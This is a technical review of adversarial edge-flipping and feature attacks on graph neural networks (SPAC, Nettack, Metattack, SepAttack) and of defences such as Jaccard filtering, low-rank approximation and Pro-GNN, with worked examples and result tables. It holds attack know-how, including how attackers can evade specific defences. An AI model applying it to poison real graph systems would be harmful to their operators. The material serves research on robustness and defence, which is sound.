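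On the path, the eigenvalue μ = 0.5 has u = (0.577, 0.289, −0.289, −0.577). For adding edge 1-4, the formula gives 2 · (−0.333) − 0.5 · 0.667 = −1.0. The true shift is −0.5, because the new edge turns the path into a cycle, where the corresponding eigenvalue is 0. For cutting edge 2-3, the formula gives +0.25, but the true shift is +0.5. The two flips therefore change the eigenvalue by the same amount, but the estimate for the first is four times as large in magnitude as the estimate for the second.

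The errors arise because the eigenvalue doesn't change linearly between no flip and a full flip. If edge 1-4 is added with weight t, the eigenvalue is (1 − t)/(2(1 + t)). Adding half the edge causes two thirds of the total shift, so the initial slope overestimates the effect of adding the whole edge. If the attacker removes a share t of edge 2-3, the eigenvalue is 1/(2 − t). Removing half the edge causes only a third of the total shift, so the initial slope underestimates the effect of removing all of it.

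Accounting for the new degrees in full, while keeping u fixed, removes part of the error. It divides the estimate by 1 + w(u_i² + u_j²). The two shifts become −0.6 and +0.3, which are closer to the true values, but the first is still twice the size of the second. The remaining error comes from the change in the eigenvector.

The path is a harsh test because one flip is a big change to a graph with three edges. In a graph with N nodes, u_i² averages 1/(N d_i) over all eigenvectors, so on Cora-ML the repair factor differs from 1 by less than a thousandth on average. The factor can still matter for eigenvectors concentrated on a few low-degree nodes.

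Bojchevski and Günnemann compared the estimated and true eigenvalues for 5,000 random flips on Cora-ML and found differences several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues. This test is lenient, because a single flip barely moves most eigenvalues of a large graph, so an estimate of no change would also look accurate. Their other test is more convincing. Across 20,000 candidate flips, the formula's loss estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with DeepWalk's actual loss, compared with 0.11 for estimates that applied perturbation theory directly to DeepWalk's matrix. That is good enough to rank candidates, even with the other simplifications in their loss.

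### SPAC's version of the formula

SPAC's Theorem 1 resembles the formula above but replaces the matrices. It uses the normalised Laplacian L, and in place of the degree matrix D it uses a diagonal matrix M that holds the row sums of L. The equation is L u = λ M u, and the estimated shift is

Δλ ≈ uᵀ( ΔL − λ diag(ΔL · 1) )u,

where 1 is a vector of ones, so ΔL · 1 contains the changes in the row sums.

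The substitution doesn't work, because the row sums of L aren't degrees. On the four-node path they are 0.293, −0.207, −0.207 and 0.293, and the equation L u = λ M u has the solutions λ = −6.40, 0, 1 and 2.57, whereas the spectrum SPAC is meant to change is 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. If all nodes have the same degree, as in a cycle, every row sum is 0 and the equation no longer determines λ.

Bojchevski and Günnemann's appendix gives a version for the Laplacian that uses the unnormalised L = D − A and the true degree matrix. It equals the formula for ∂λ/∂a_ij above, multiplied by w. For the normalised Laplacian, the eigenvalue equation is the ordinary L û = λ û, and the correct first-order shift is ûᵀ ΔL û, without the row-sum term.

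The table shows how much harm the extra term does. It gives the estimated spectral distance for the two flips on the path, calculated with the ordinary eigenvectors in the SPAC formula.

| Estimate | Add 1-4 | Cut 2-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distance | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann's formula | 1.414 | 0.354 |
| SPAC's Theorem 1 | 0.691 | 0.752 |
| Theorem 1 without the row-sum term | 0.749 | 0.631 |

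SPAC's estimate is much closer than Bojchevski and Günnemann's, despite the mistake. SPAC-approx builds the changed Laplacian and subtracts the original, so the effect of the new degrees on L is exact, and only the step from L to its eigenvalues is approximate. However, ΔL then has many more nonzero entries. The row-sum term reverses the order of the two flips. It also produces an estimated shift of about −0.11 in the top eigenvalue when edge 1-4 is added, although that eigenvalue doesn't move. The term is multiplied by λ, so it distorts high frequencies the most, and a third of the eigenvalues SPAC-approx uses are high-frequency.

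The theorem also equates λ − λ′ with λ′ − λ, but this sign error doesn't affect the distance, which squares the shifts. Anyone reimplementing SPAC-approx should drop the row-sum term, which makes the formula simpler and correct to first order.

### Ranking edges without gradient ascent

If a formula can score single flips quickly, the attacker doesn't need gradient ascent. Bojchevski and Günnemann's general attack samples 20,000 missing edges as candidates for addition, because scoring all of them would take too long. For removal, it considers every existing edge except one per node, which it sets aside so that no node becomes isolated. It scores each candidate once on the original graph and flips the highest-scoring ones until the budget runs out. Updating the exact eigenvalues along the way brought no benefit, and estimating the eigenvalues took a few seconds on their graphs. Unlike SPAC's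 relaxation, the method ignores interactions between flips.

There are still few spectral attacks, and Mafi and colleagues note that research has applied the spectral view mostly to defences. Spectral Edge Attacks (SEA), a December 2025 preprint by Yongyu Wang, also ranks edges instead of ascending a gradient. It uses eigenvectors to give each node coordinates, called a spectral embedding, and computes a robustness score for each pair of nodes from them. One variant deletes edges and the other adds them. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) uses the same idea as a defence by removing the edges that score as least robust.

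Unlike SPAC, SEA is a white-box attack on a trained model at test time. Wang tested it on Citeseer with budgets of 5% to 30% of the edges and compared it with random deletion. Random deletion is a weak baseline, so the comparison can't show whether the spectral score finds better edges than SPAC, PGD or even DICE. The higher budgets are also several times the 5% that most of the other attacks use.

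Wang has since replaced the preprint's text with an unrelated paper, *T2T-LA* (Wang, 2025), so SEA is better evidence that a ranking attack is possible than that it works well.

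## Attack strength with and without a spectral term

SPAC can run alone, using only the graph, or its spectral distance can be added to the objective of an attack that already has a classification loss. Lin and colleagues tested both forms. The first shows how much damage an attacker can do without labels or a model, and the second shows whether the spectral distance still helps an attacker who has them.

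### The combined objective

In the combined form, the attacker chooses the edge flips that maximise

Σ ℓ_atk( f_θ*(A′, X)_i, y_i ) + β · ‖Λ − Λ′‖₂,

where the sum runs over the test nodes, ℓ_atk is a classification loss such as cross-entropy, and β sets the weight of the spectral distance. The weights θ* are those of the trained model. With β = 0 only the classification loss remains, so every combined attack has an obvious baseline.

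Lin and colleagues set β to 1.4 on Cora, 0.8 on Citeseer, 13 on BlogCatalog and 15 on PolBlogs. They recommend making β proportional to the graph's density, the share of node pairs that have an edge, and all four values are 1,000 times the density. They therefore had one constant to tune instead of four, which leaves less room for fitting β to the results. They found the rule by experiment and don't say which nodes they used to choose it.

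The table uses the four-node path to show the effect of β. It lists the surrogate's cross-entropy, summed over the four nodes, and the combined objective for two values of β. The cross-entropy is 1.91 on the clean path.

| Flip | Cross-entropy | Spectral distance | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1-4 | 2.56 | 0.707 | 3.26 | 6.09 |
| Add 1-3 | 2.30 | 0.384 | 2.69 | 4.22 |
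| Remove 1-2 | 1.99 | 0.707 | 2.70 | 5.52 |
| Remove 2-3 | 1.25 | 0.707 | 1.96 | 4.79 |

Adding edge 1-4 and removing edge 2-3 have the same spectral distance but opposite effects on the classifier. The classification loss breaks this tie, and the attacker ranks adding 1-4 first at any β. The order of the other flips depends on β. When β is above about 3.25, the attacker prefers removing 2-3, which gives every node a perfect margin, to adding 1-3, which lowers every margin. If β is too large, the attacker can use some of its budget on flips that help the classifier.

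β also has no meaning apart from the scale of the loss. The formula sums the loss over the test nodes. Someone who reimplements the attack with an average, the default in common software libraries, would give the spectral distance 1,000 times as much weight on 1,000 test nodes. Lin and colleagues report that the evasion attack with cross-entropy was about equally strong for different values of β, and conclude that the method needs little tuning. But stable results are also what one would see if the spectral term made little difference.

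Before the first flip in the combined versions of Metattack, the graph differs from the clean graph only by the tiny noise that separates repeated eigenvalues, so that noise alone determines the direction of the spectral gradient. From the second flip on, the spectral distance reflects real changes to the graph.

### SPAC on its own

For each graph, Lin and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on 20 labelled nodes per class and measured the misclassification rate on 1,000 random test nodes. The attacker could flip 5% of the edges, or 264 on Cora and 8,587 on BlogCatalog. The table gives the misclassification rate (%) under evasion and then under poisoning.

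| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 29.5 | 12.8 | 27.6 |
| Random flips | 18.9 / 18.9 | 30.1 / 30.9 | 15.3 / 12.6 | 28.0 / 27.7 |
| DICE | 20.5 / 20.7 | 30.8 / 31.0 | 20.2 / 24.6 | 32.9 / 30.6 |
| GF-Attack | 19.8 / 19.5 | 31.1 / 30.6 | 17.9 / 20.2 | 33.3 / 33.4 |
| SPAC | 22.0 / 22.2 | 31.4 / 33.8 | 21.2 / 23.4 | 35.4 / 47.8 |
| SPAC-approx | 21.2 / 21.5 | 30.5 / 32.2 | 20.8 / 22.0 | 34.1 / 45.4 |

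SPAC beats GF-Attack in all eight comparisons and DICE in seven. The result against DICE is more impressive because DICE uses the true labels and SPAC uses none. SPAC-approx is faster than SPAC but 0.4 to 2.4 points weaker.

SPAC usually does little damage in absolute terms. On Cora, poisoning with SPAC adds 38 errors among the 1,000 test nodes compared with training on the clean graph. Meta-Self, which uses labels and a surrogate, adds 243 with the same budget. The exception is BlogCatalog, where SPAC raises the misclassification rate by 20 points under poisoning but by only 8 under evasion. Lin and colleagues don't explain this difference, and neither DICE nor GF-Attack shows a similar one.

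### What the spectral term adds

Lin and colleagues added the spectral distance to five attacks. Two are evasion attacks (PGD with a cross-entropy loss and PGD with a margin loss), and three are poisoning attacks (Max-Min, Meta-Train and Meta-Self). The table gives the misclassification rate (%) without the spectral term and then with it.

| Base attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | BlogCatalog |
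|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 23.7 → 25.5 | 34.9 → 35.2 | 16.7 → 18.8 | 44.1 → 45.8 |
| PGD, margin | 24.9 → 26.0 | 38.8 → 39.5 | 21.6 → 22.9 | 44.7 → 46.4 |
| Max-Min | 24.0 → 25.5 | 35.9 → 37.5 | 16.7 → 18.8 | 48.9 → 50.4 |
| Meta-Train | 29.0 → 28.5 | 39.2 → 41.2 | 27.4 → 29.8 | 36.0 → 37.7 |
| Meta-Self | 42.7 → 48.9 | 49.9 → 50.8 | 47.8 → 47.2 | 59.0 → 59.9 |

The rate goes up in 18 of the 20 pairs. The typical gain is about 1.5 points, or 15 of the 1,000 test nodes. The gain for Meta-Self on Cora, 6.2 points, is more than twice any other in the table.

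If the spectral term had no effect, about half of the 20 changes should be negative, and 18 increases would be very unlikely. The pairs aren't independent, since they share four graphs and possibly the same labelled nodes, but the term probably helps a little.

The size of the gain in any one pair is much less certain, because the table has no error bars. Even after averaging over 50 trained models, Zügner and Günnemann had 95% confidence intervals of ±1.0 points for Meta-Self on Cora-ML and ±2.9 for Meta-Train on PolBlogs. Most gains from the spectral term are no larger than that. Only the 6.2-point gain for Meta-Self on Cora clearly stands out, and Meta-Self gains less on the other graphs.

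PolBlogs has two classes, so a model that guesses is wrong about half the time. Meta-Self reaches 47.8% without the spectral term, which leaves the term little room to add anything, so the small decrease with it is weak evidence against it. PGD with cross-entropy and Max-Min have exactly the same two rates on PolBlogs, 16.7% and 18.8%. Because one is an evasion attack and the other a poisoning attack, this match is more likely a copying error than a coincidence.

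SPAC alone also does more damage on PolBlogs than either of these two attacks does with the spectral term added. It reaches 21.2% under evasion and 23.4% under poisoning, against 18.8% for each of the combined attacks. The attacker with labels does worse here than the one without them, which suggests that cross-entropy guides the search poorly. The margin loss does better on PolBlogs, with 21.6% without the spectral term and 22.9% with it.

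Cross-entropy wastes budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies, and the spectral term may help only by moving some flips elsewhere. If so, much of its gain should disappear with a loss that avoids this waste. With GraD's loss, Liu and colleagues improved on Meta-Self by 4.4 to 6.3 points on Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs. This improvement was larger and more consistent than the one Meta-Self got from the spectral term on the same graphs, although the experiments used different settings. GraD came out after SPAC, so Lin and colleagues couldn't have tested the two together. Their closest test used the margin loss, and the spectral term still helped on all four graphs.

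No other group seems to have published a rerun of SPAC. Ngo and colleagues left SPAC and Metattack out of their benchmark, which covers targeted attacks. They warn that researchers often test new attacks under more favourable conditions than the baselines, and that fixed data splits and attack-specific settings bias the results. They ask for several random splits with standard deviations, properly tuned victim models, and tests against models with and without a defence. SPAC's main results have no standard deviations and cover only an undefended GCN. A convincing rerun would test each attack with β = 0 and with β > 0 on the same splits and from the same starting weights, and report the spread of the differences.

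Lin and colleagues also didn't compare SPAC with Nettack. A direct comparison would need some adaptation, because Nettack uses its whole budget to attack one node and SPAC has no target node.

### Why Meta-Self looks so much stronger here

With a budget of 5% of the edges, Meta-Self raised the GCN's misclassification rate to 24.5% on Cora-ML in its own paper, and to 42.7% on Cora in Lin and colleagues' tests. The corresponding rates were 34.6% and 49.9% on Citeseer, and 22.5% and 47.8% on PolBlogs. The two experiments used the same budget but differed in almost everything else.

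| | Zügner and Günnemann | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | Cora-ML, 2,810 nodes | Cora, 2,708 nodes |
| Citeseer | 2,110 nodes | 3,312 nodes |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 nodes | 1,490 nodes |
| Labelled nodes | 10% of the graph | 20 per class |
| Nodes tested | All unlabelled nodes | 1,000 random nodes |
| Graph at test time | Poisoned | Clean |
| Degree test | Enforced | None stated |

The number of labelled nodes probably matters most. Yoon and colleagues found that nearly all of Meta-Self's flips are on edges with a labelled node at one end, so fewer labelled nodes mean more flips for each. On Citeseer, the attacker had about 0.9 flips per labelled node in the original experiment and 1.9 in Lin and colleagues' version. On PolBlogs, the ratio rose from about 7 to 21. The average blog there has only 22 links, so the attacker could nearly double the neighbourhood of every labelled blog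 with false links. A model with 40 training examples also has fewer clean ones to learn from.

The choice of test nodes may add to this. In Lin and colleagues' formula, Meta-Self's loss covers only the test nodes, while the original loss covers all unlabelled nodes. If their code follows the formula, the attacker on Cora can aim 264 flips at the 1,000 test nodes. The original attack on Cora-ML spread 399 flips over 2,529 unlabelled nodes, about 40% fewer flips per node.

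The choice of graph doesn't explain much on Cora. Liu and colleagues also ran Meta-Self on Cora, and it reached a misclassification rate of only 24.2%. The choice of graph matters more on PolBlogs, where Lin and colleagues' version has 268 more blogs than Zügner and Günnemann's but only one more link, so at least 266 blogs have no links. The blogs have no features either, so the model can only guess. Wrong guesses on half of these blogs would add about nine points to the misclassification rate, more than enough to explain why the clean rate is 12.8% in Lin and colleagues' paper and 6.4% in Zügner and Günnemann's.

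Two of the differences can't explain the larger numbers. The degree test hardly weakens Metattack, and testing on the clean graph should, if anything, make poisoning look weaker. In the experiment with swapped weights, the model trained on the poisoned graph did better on the clean graph than on the poisoned one. Testing on the clean graph also differs from the usual poisoning scenario, in which the false edges are still there when the operator uses the model.

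Lin and colleagues' baselines therefore aren't comparable with Metattack's published results. The comparison between an attack with and without the spectral term is still valid, since both versions use the same setting. But the 48.9% for the combined attack on Cora was measured on a GCN with 140 labelled nodes, so it shouldn't be compared with the 24.5% in the Metattack paper.

The formulas for the two PGD evasion attacks use the true labels of the test nodes, but in the description of the experiments, the attacker uses the classifier's predictions. If the code used the true labels, the attacker knew more than a real one would, which would make the attacks look stronger both with and without the spectral term.

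### Which edges the spectral term favours

Lin and colleagues compared two evasion attacks on Cora, PGD with cross-entropy and the same attack with the spectral distance added. The combined attack added more edges between classes and removed fewer of them. It therefore shifted both the eigenvalues and the edges further in the direction that harms a GCN under homophily. The budget was 40% of the edges, eight times the budget in the results above, so the pattern may be weaker at 5%.

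The combined objective also spread the spectrum out more, with the high eigenvalues higher and the low eigenvalues lower than in the graph attacked with PGD alone. Some of this is unavoidable, because the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian always add up to the number of nodes if no node is isolated, so an attacker can't raise some without lowering others. Lin and colleagues plotted the difference between the spectra of the two attacked graphs, so the plot doesn't show whether the low eigenvalues fell below those of the clean graph.

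When run alone on a random geometric graph, in which nearby points are linked and form clusters, SPAC used a 5% budget to add edges between clusters and remove edges inside them. An attacker would want these changes wherever clusters match classes, and SPAC made them without any labels.

### Later spectral attacks

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *SD-Attack* that most spectral attacks can hardly affect a chosen node because eigenvalues describe the whole graph. Their attack instead maximises a "spectral density distance", which compares the local structure around the target before and after the changes. Like SPAC, it doesn't depend on a particular model, and it uses perturbation theory to save time. They report that it worked on three datasets.

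A node's spectral density usually means the spectrum with each eigenvalue weighted by the square of its eigenvector's entry at that node. On the four-node path, the eigenvalues 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 have weights 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6 at node 1, and 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 at node 2. The density therefore distinguishes the path's end nodes from its middle nodes, which the plain spectrum can't do, but it ignores classes and features. Nettack's attack on node 1 adds 1-4 and removes 1-2, which leaves node 1 at the end of another four-node path. Its spectral density is unchanged, but the surrogate now misclassifies it.

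The SEA edge ranking can also guide an attack that only reweights existing edges. In *SEA*, Wang (2025) doubled the weight of the 10% of Cora's edges that ranked as least robust. The GCN's accuracy fell by 1.23 points from 89.54%, while doubling the weight of random edges, again the only baseline, raised it by 0.25 points. The drop was 1.04 points for a GAT and 0.62 for GraphSAGE, a model that averages over neighbours. The ranking clearly does better than chance, but the damage is small for so many changed edges. This isn't surprising, because most of Cora's links join papers on the same topic, and giving them more weight often helps the classifier.

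### A closed-form attack on features

Mafi and colleagues used the graph's spectrum to derive SepAttack, which requires no search. It changes node features, not edges, so it isn't a structure attack. It is also white-box, since it needs the victim model's trained weights.

Their starting point is the linear surrogate. If the attacker adds ΔX to the features, the scores of an L-layer model change by Â^L ΔX W. The attacker wants to make this change as large as possible, measured by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, while the sum of the squared entries of ΔX stays within a budget γ. The best choice is

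ΔX = √γ · v₁ w₁ᵀ.

The vector v₁ determines how much of the change each node gets. It is the eigenvector of Â with eigenvalue 1, and its entry for a node with degree d is proportional to √(d + 1). In a connected graph, repeated averaging over neighbours shrinks every other pattern but leaves this one intact, so smoothing does not weaken the change. The vector w₁ is the combination of features that the trained weights amplify most. Mafi and colleagues call the result a separation principle because v₁ depends only on the graph and w₁ only on the weights.

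On the four-node path, v₁ is (0.447, 0.548, 0.548, 0.447). Suppose each node has a single feature, +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the surrogate has a weight of 1. Adding δ times v₁ to the features raises each node's score by the same multiple of its entry in v₁. Node 3 becomes misclassified once δ passes 0.68, and node 4 once it passes 1.39, but nodes 1 and 2 move further into their own class as δ grows. Reversing the sign would misclassify nodes 1 and 2 instead. The objective has the same weakness as spectral distance because it measures how far the output moves, not how many predictions change. SepAttack tries both signs and keeps the more harmful one.

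To compare the attack with Nettack, Mafi and colleagues derived a single-target version. They restricted Nettack to feature changes as well, and used 40 correctly classified targets in each of five runs. The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified under each attack in direct mode, where the attacker changes only the target's own features.

| Attack | Cora, 1 change | Cora, 5 changes | Citeseer, 1 change | Citeseer, 5 changes |
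|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | 13.0 | 23.0 | 8.5 | 19.5 |
| Nettack | 8.0 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |

SepAttack also did better when the attacker could change only the features of the target's neighbours. On Cora it took 5 milliseconds per target, compared with 352 for Nettack, which made it about 70 times as fast. On Citeseer it was about 35 times as fast.

SepAttack is faster than Nettack, but its higher success rate probably has little to do with the spectrum. Its score for changing a feature multiplies the node's influence on the target by the difference between the weights of two classes, and Nettack's feature gradient is the same product. With the same weights and the same two classes, both attacks would rank the candidate changes in the same order. SepAttack's lead could come from its access to the victim's weights, since Nettack normally trains its own surrogate, or from Nettack's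 test on added words. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. On Cora, the lead with five changes is seven of 200 targets.

Feature changes are also weak attacks on these graphs. Five feature changes fooled the GCN on at most 23% of the targets, whereas in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, one Nettack edge flip fooled a retrained GCN on about a third of the Cora targets.

The global version of SepAttack has a similarly mixed record. Mafi and colleagues compared it on a trained GCN with a 40-step PGD attack on features, using the same budget for both. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

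| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | 17.2 | 12.5 | 57.4 | 43.7 |
| PGD | 23.0 | 24.1 | 76.2 | 64.1 |

PGD did more damage on all four graphs. The closed formula is optimal only for maximizing the change in the linear surrogate's output, while PGD follows the loss of the real model. SepAttack did more damage on three small networks of web pages in which linked pages mostly differ in class, and on two of them its results varied much less between runs. But Mafi and colleagues report that the largest eigenvalue of Â on these graphs is above 2. The largest eigenvalue is exactly 1 for any undirected graph, so the matrices they used can't have been symmetric, and their theorem doesn't cover them.

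SepAttack transfers better to other models when the features are continuous. On Cora-ML and PubMed, which have continuous features, the accuracy loss for four other architectures was within a few percent of the GCN's. On Cora and Citeseer, where each feature is 0 or 1, the loss was 20% to 73% of the GCN's, and PGD transferred better in every case. The graph part of the attack is the same for all the models, so the difference must come from w₁, which the models share only on the datasets with continuous features.

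Mafi and colleagues leave a version for edges to future work. It would be harder to derive, because a feature change enters the surrogate linearly and leaves Â unchanged, while an edge flip changes both Â and the eigenvector the formula relies on.

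## Traces the attacks leave and the defences that use them

Nettack and Metattack pass the degree test with little loss of effectiveness, but their false edges disturb other properties of the graph. In 2019 and 2020, three groups of researchers identified such properties, and each built a defence that cleans the graph before or during training. All three defences did well in the papers that introduced them, but later attacks designed against them removed most of the gains.

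### Neighbours with nothing in common

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one that tested the linear surrogate as a classifier, looked at which nodes an attack connects in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*. In one Cora example, Nettack attacked a paper with three links by cutting its link to a paper with a similar vocabulary and adding links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

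Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two papers as the number of words found in both divided by the number found in at least one. Two papers with 18 words each and four in common have a similarity of 4/32, or 0.125.

Their defence deletes every edge between papers with a similarity of 0 and then trains the GCN as usual. They tested it on 40 target nodes per graph, retraining the model after each attack. The table gives the share of targets classified correctly. IG-JSMA is their own attack, which averages the gradient over the course of a flip.

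| Attack | Cora, no filter | Cora, filter | Citeseer, no filter | Citeseer, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 0.025 | 0.600 | 0.025 | 0.775 |
| Fast gradient attack | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 0.825 |
| IG-JSMA | 0 | 0.750 | 0.025 | 0.800 |

The filter added less than eight seconds to training and left accuracy on the clean graphs almost unchanged (80.9% before and 80.7% after on Cora). It needs node features, so it can't protect a graph without them, such as PolBlogs.

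Wu and colleagues conclude that the defence works whatever the attack, because all the attacks they tried target similar edges. However, none of those attackers knew about the filter, and one who does can avoid the edges it deletes. If every paper had 18 words drawn evenly from Cora's list of 1,433, two random papers would share at least one word about 20% of the time, which leaves around 550 possible false neighbours for each target that the filter would not delete. Real papers share common words more often, so the true number is probably higher. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) presents an attack that avoids the filter in this way, by forbidding any new link between nodes whose Jaccard similarity is below a threshold.

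### Small singular values

*All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, 2020) compared the singular values of the adjacency matrix A before and after Nettack attacked one node. The attack changed the small singular values but barely moved the large ones. The largest describe broad patterns, such as big communities and well-connected hubs, while the small ones describe local detail. These singular values are the absolute values of A's eigenvalues, so they differ from the Laplacian spectrum that SPAC changes.

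The matrix of changes from n edge flips at one node has a largest singular value of exactly √n. Nettack's budget for a target with d edges is d + 2, so a target with three edges gets five flips, and the matrix of those changes has a largest singular value of about 2.24. A rank-r approximation keeps only the r largest components of the attacked matrix. If the smallest of these has a singular value σ_r above √(d + 2), Entezari and colleagues expect the approximation to discard the attack. By this rule, the defence should fail only for targets with more than σ_r² − 2 edges. With r = 10, they estimate that at most 0.4% of nodes in any of their three graphs have σ_r² or more edges.

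They replaced both the adjacency matrix and the feature matrix with rank-10 approximations and retrained the GCN. They also built a stronger test, an attack called LowBlow. It replaces some of the largest components of Nettack's matrix of changes with those of the clean graph, so the changes end up in the part the defence keeps. The table gives the share of targets classified correctly.

| Model and attack | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PolBlogs |
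|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean graph | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| GCN, Nettack | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| GCN, LowBlow | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Rank-10 GCN, clean graph | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Rank-10 GCN, Nettack | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Rank-10 GCN, LowBlow | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

LowBlow halves the defence's success, but it fails the test for preserving the degree distribution. When Entezari and colleagues restricted it to edges that pass this test, its changes moved back to the small singular values. They conclude that an unnoticeable attack must affect the small singular values, where a low-rank approximation can remove it.

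That conclusion is too strong. LowBlow is only one attack, and it outputs a dense matrix of fractional values rather than a set of edge flips, so it is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with real edges. The rule about √(d + 2) also depends only on the size of the changes. If the changes line up with the large components, the approximation keeps them however small they are.

The four-node path shows how this can happen. Its adjacency matrix has singular values 1.62, 1.62, 0.62 and 0.62. Adding edge 1-4, Nettack's first choice against node 1, turns the path into a cycle with singular values 2, 2, 0 and 0. A rank-2 approximation reproduces the cycle exactly, including the false edge, but distorts the clean path.

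Later work has kept the low-rank approach and tried to fix its weaknesses. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) extends the same observation about singular values to Metattack. *GARNET* (2022) builds a new graph by linking each node to its nearest neighbours in a low-rank representation. In its test against LowBlow on Cora, the older low-rank defences did worse than the same GNN without any defence, and GARNET performed best.

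### Rank and smoothness under Metattack

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020) found in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* that Metattack, a global attack, enlarges the singular values of the adjacency matrix A, quickly raises its rank (the number of nonzero singular values), and tends to link nodes with very different features. Removing the attack's edges from the poisoned graph also lowered the rank faster than removing original edges.

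The singular values grow partly because Metattack adds more edges than it removes. Their squares always add up to twice the number of edges, and about 81% of Metattack's flips on Cora-ML are insertions. With a 25% budget, that mix would raise the number of edges, and therefore the sum of squares, by 15%. Random insertions would also raise the sum. The findings about rank and features are better evidence of an effect specific to the attack.

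Their defence, Pro-GNN, treats the graph as something to learn. It looks for a matrix S of edge weights between 0 and 1 that minimises

‖A − S‖² + α‖S‖₁ + β‖S‖_* + λ tr(Xᵀ L_S X) + γ L_train.

The first term keeps S close to the poisoned graph. ‖S‖₁, the sum of the absolute entries, favours few edges, and ‖S‖_*, the sum of the singular values, favours a low rank. The trace term uses L_S, the normalised Laplacian of S, to measure how much features differ across edges. L_train is the GNN's training loss. Pro-GNN alternates between one step on S and several steps on the GNN's weights. After each gradient step on S, it subtracts a small constant from every singular value, then subtracts one from every entry, and clips the result to the permitted range.

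These properties react differently on the path. The last column is the trace term for a single feature that is +1 for class A and −1 for class B.

| Graph | Same-class edges | Rank of A | Sum of singular values | Trace term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean path 1-2-3-4 | 2 of 3 | 4 | 4.47 | 2.17 |
| Add 1-4 | 2 of 4 | 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Cut 2-3 | 2 of 2 | 4 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Attacked path 1-3-2-4 | 0 of 3 | 4 | 4.47 | 7.83 |

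Rank and singular values don't help here because they can't distinguish the last graph from the clean one, and adding the harmful edge 1-4 lowers the rank. The trace term orders the four graphs correctly and separates adding 1-4 from cutting 2-3, which spectral distance can't do. A graph this small has no real communities, so the table is weak evidence of how rank behaves on Cora, but it shows why features add information that the edges alone don't contain.

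Jin and colleagues poisoned the graphs with Metattack, using a variant that needs less computation on PubMed, and trained each defence on the result. The table gives accuracy (%) with 5% and 25% of the edges changed. The last row shows a GCN that ignores all links, so the attack can't affect it.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 76.6 / 47.5 | 70.9 / 56.9 | 83.1 / 75.5 |
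| Jaccard filter | 79.1 / 60.8 | 70.5 / 59.9 | 86.4 / 83.7 |
| Low-rank approximation | 78.4 / 52.1 | 68.8 / 57.2 | 83.4 / 82.7 |
| Pro-GNN | 82.3 / 69.7 | 72.9 / 69.0 | 87.2 / 86.8 |
| GCN without links | 62.1 | 63.8 | 84.1 |

Pro-GNN is clearly the best of these. When an attack changes 25% of the edges, both older defences do worse on all three graphs than a model that ignores the links. On Citeseer they already do worse than an undefended GCN at 5%. Pro-GNN's feature term matters most under heavy attack. On Cora with 25% of the edges changed, removing it lowers accuracy from 69.7% to 56.5%.

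### Falling homophily

Metattack mostly links nodes of different classes, so it lowers homophily. The drop is small when averaged over the whole graph. In the largest connected component of Cora, 80.4% of the 5,069 edges join papers on the same topic. If Metattack's flips there had the same mix as on Cora-ML, a 5% budget would lower that share to about 78%, and a 25% budget to about 68%.

A defender can't observe this drop directly, because knowing whether an edge crosses classes requires the labels of both its nodes. With 10% of nodes labelled, only about one edge in a hundred has a label at both ends. Yoon and colleagues' Citeseer experiment showed that Metattack also rarely modifies edges between labelled nodes. A defender would have to predict the missing classes with a model trained on the poisoned graph. The Jaccard filter and Pro-GNN avoid this problem by using node features in place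 of classes.

### Would a spectral attack be easier to spot?

SPAC tries to change the spectrum as much as possible, so a spectral defence might catch it easily. No published experiment seems to have tested this. Lin and colleagues ran SPAC only against an undefended GCN, so what follows is inference.

The SPAC paper's plot of the spectrum, with its higher high eigenvalues and lower low ones, can't be compared directly with Entezari and colleagues' result, because it compares two attacked graphs, while they compared an attacked graph with a clean one. The two papers also use different matrices, so "high frequency" means different things in them. In a graph where every node has degree d, an eigenvalue λ of the normalized Laplacian corresponds to a singular value d·|1 − λ| of the adjacency matrix. Both ends of SPAC's spectrum therefore correspond to large singular values, and the small singular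 values that Nettack disturbs correspond to the middle.

On that reasoning, a low-rank approximation would keep SPAC's changes, since pushing eigenvalues towards 0 and 2 enlarges the components that the approximation retains. But real graphs have very uneven degrees, which could lead it to discard those changes instead. A new edge adds an entry of size 0.5 to the normalised Laplacian if its two nodes each had one edge before, but only 0.09 if each had ten. SPAC may therefore favour changes at nodes with few edges. In the unnormalised matrix A, every edge has the same weight and high-degree nodes largely determine the largest singular values, so a low-rank approximation of A would tend to discard edges between low-degree nodes. The second argument seems stronger for sparse citation graphs, but only an experiment could settle the question.

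Detecting SPAC from the size of the spectral shift is hard because the defender needs the clean spectrum for comparison. A defender who still has the clean graph can find every flip by comparing the two edge lists, without computing eigenvalues. Without the clean graph, the defender can't tell an attack from ordinary growth, since new papers and citations also shift the spectrum.

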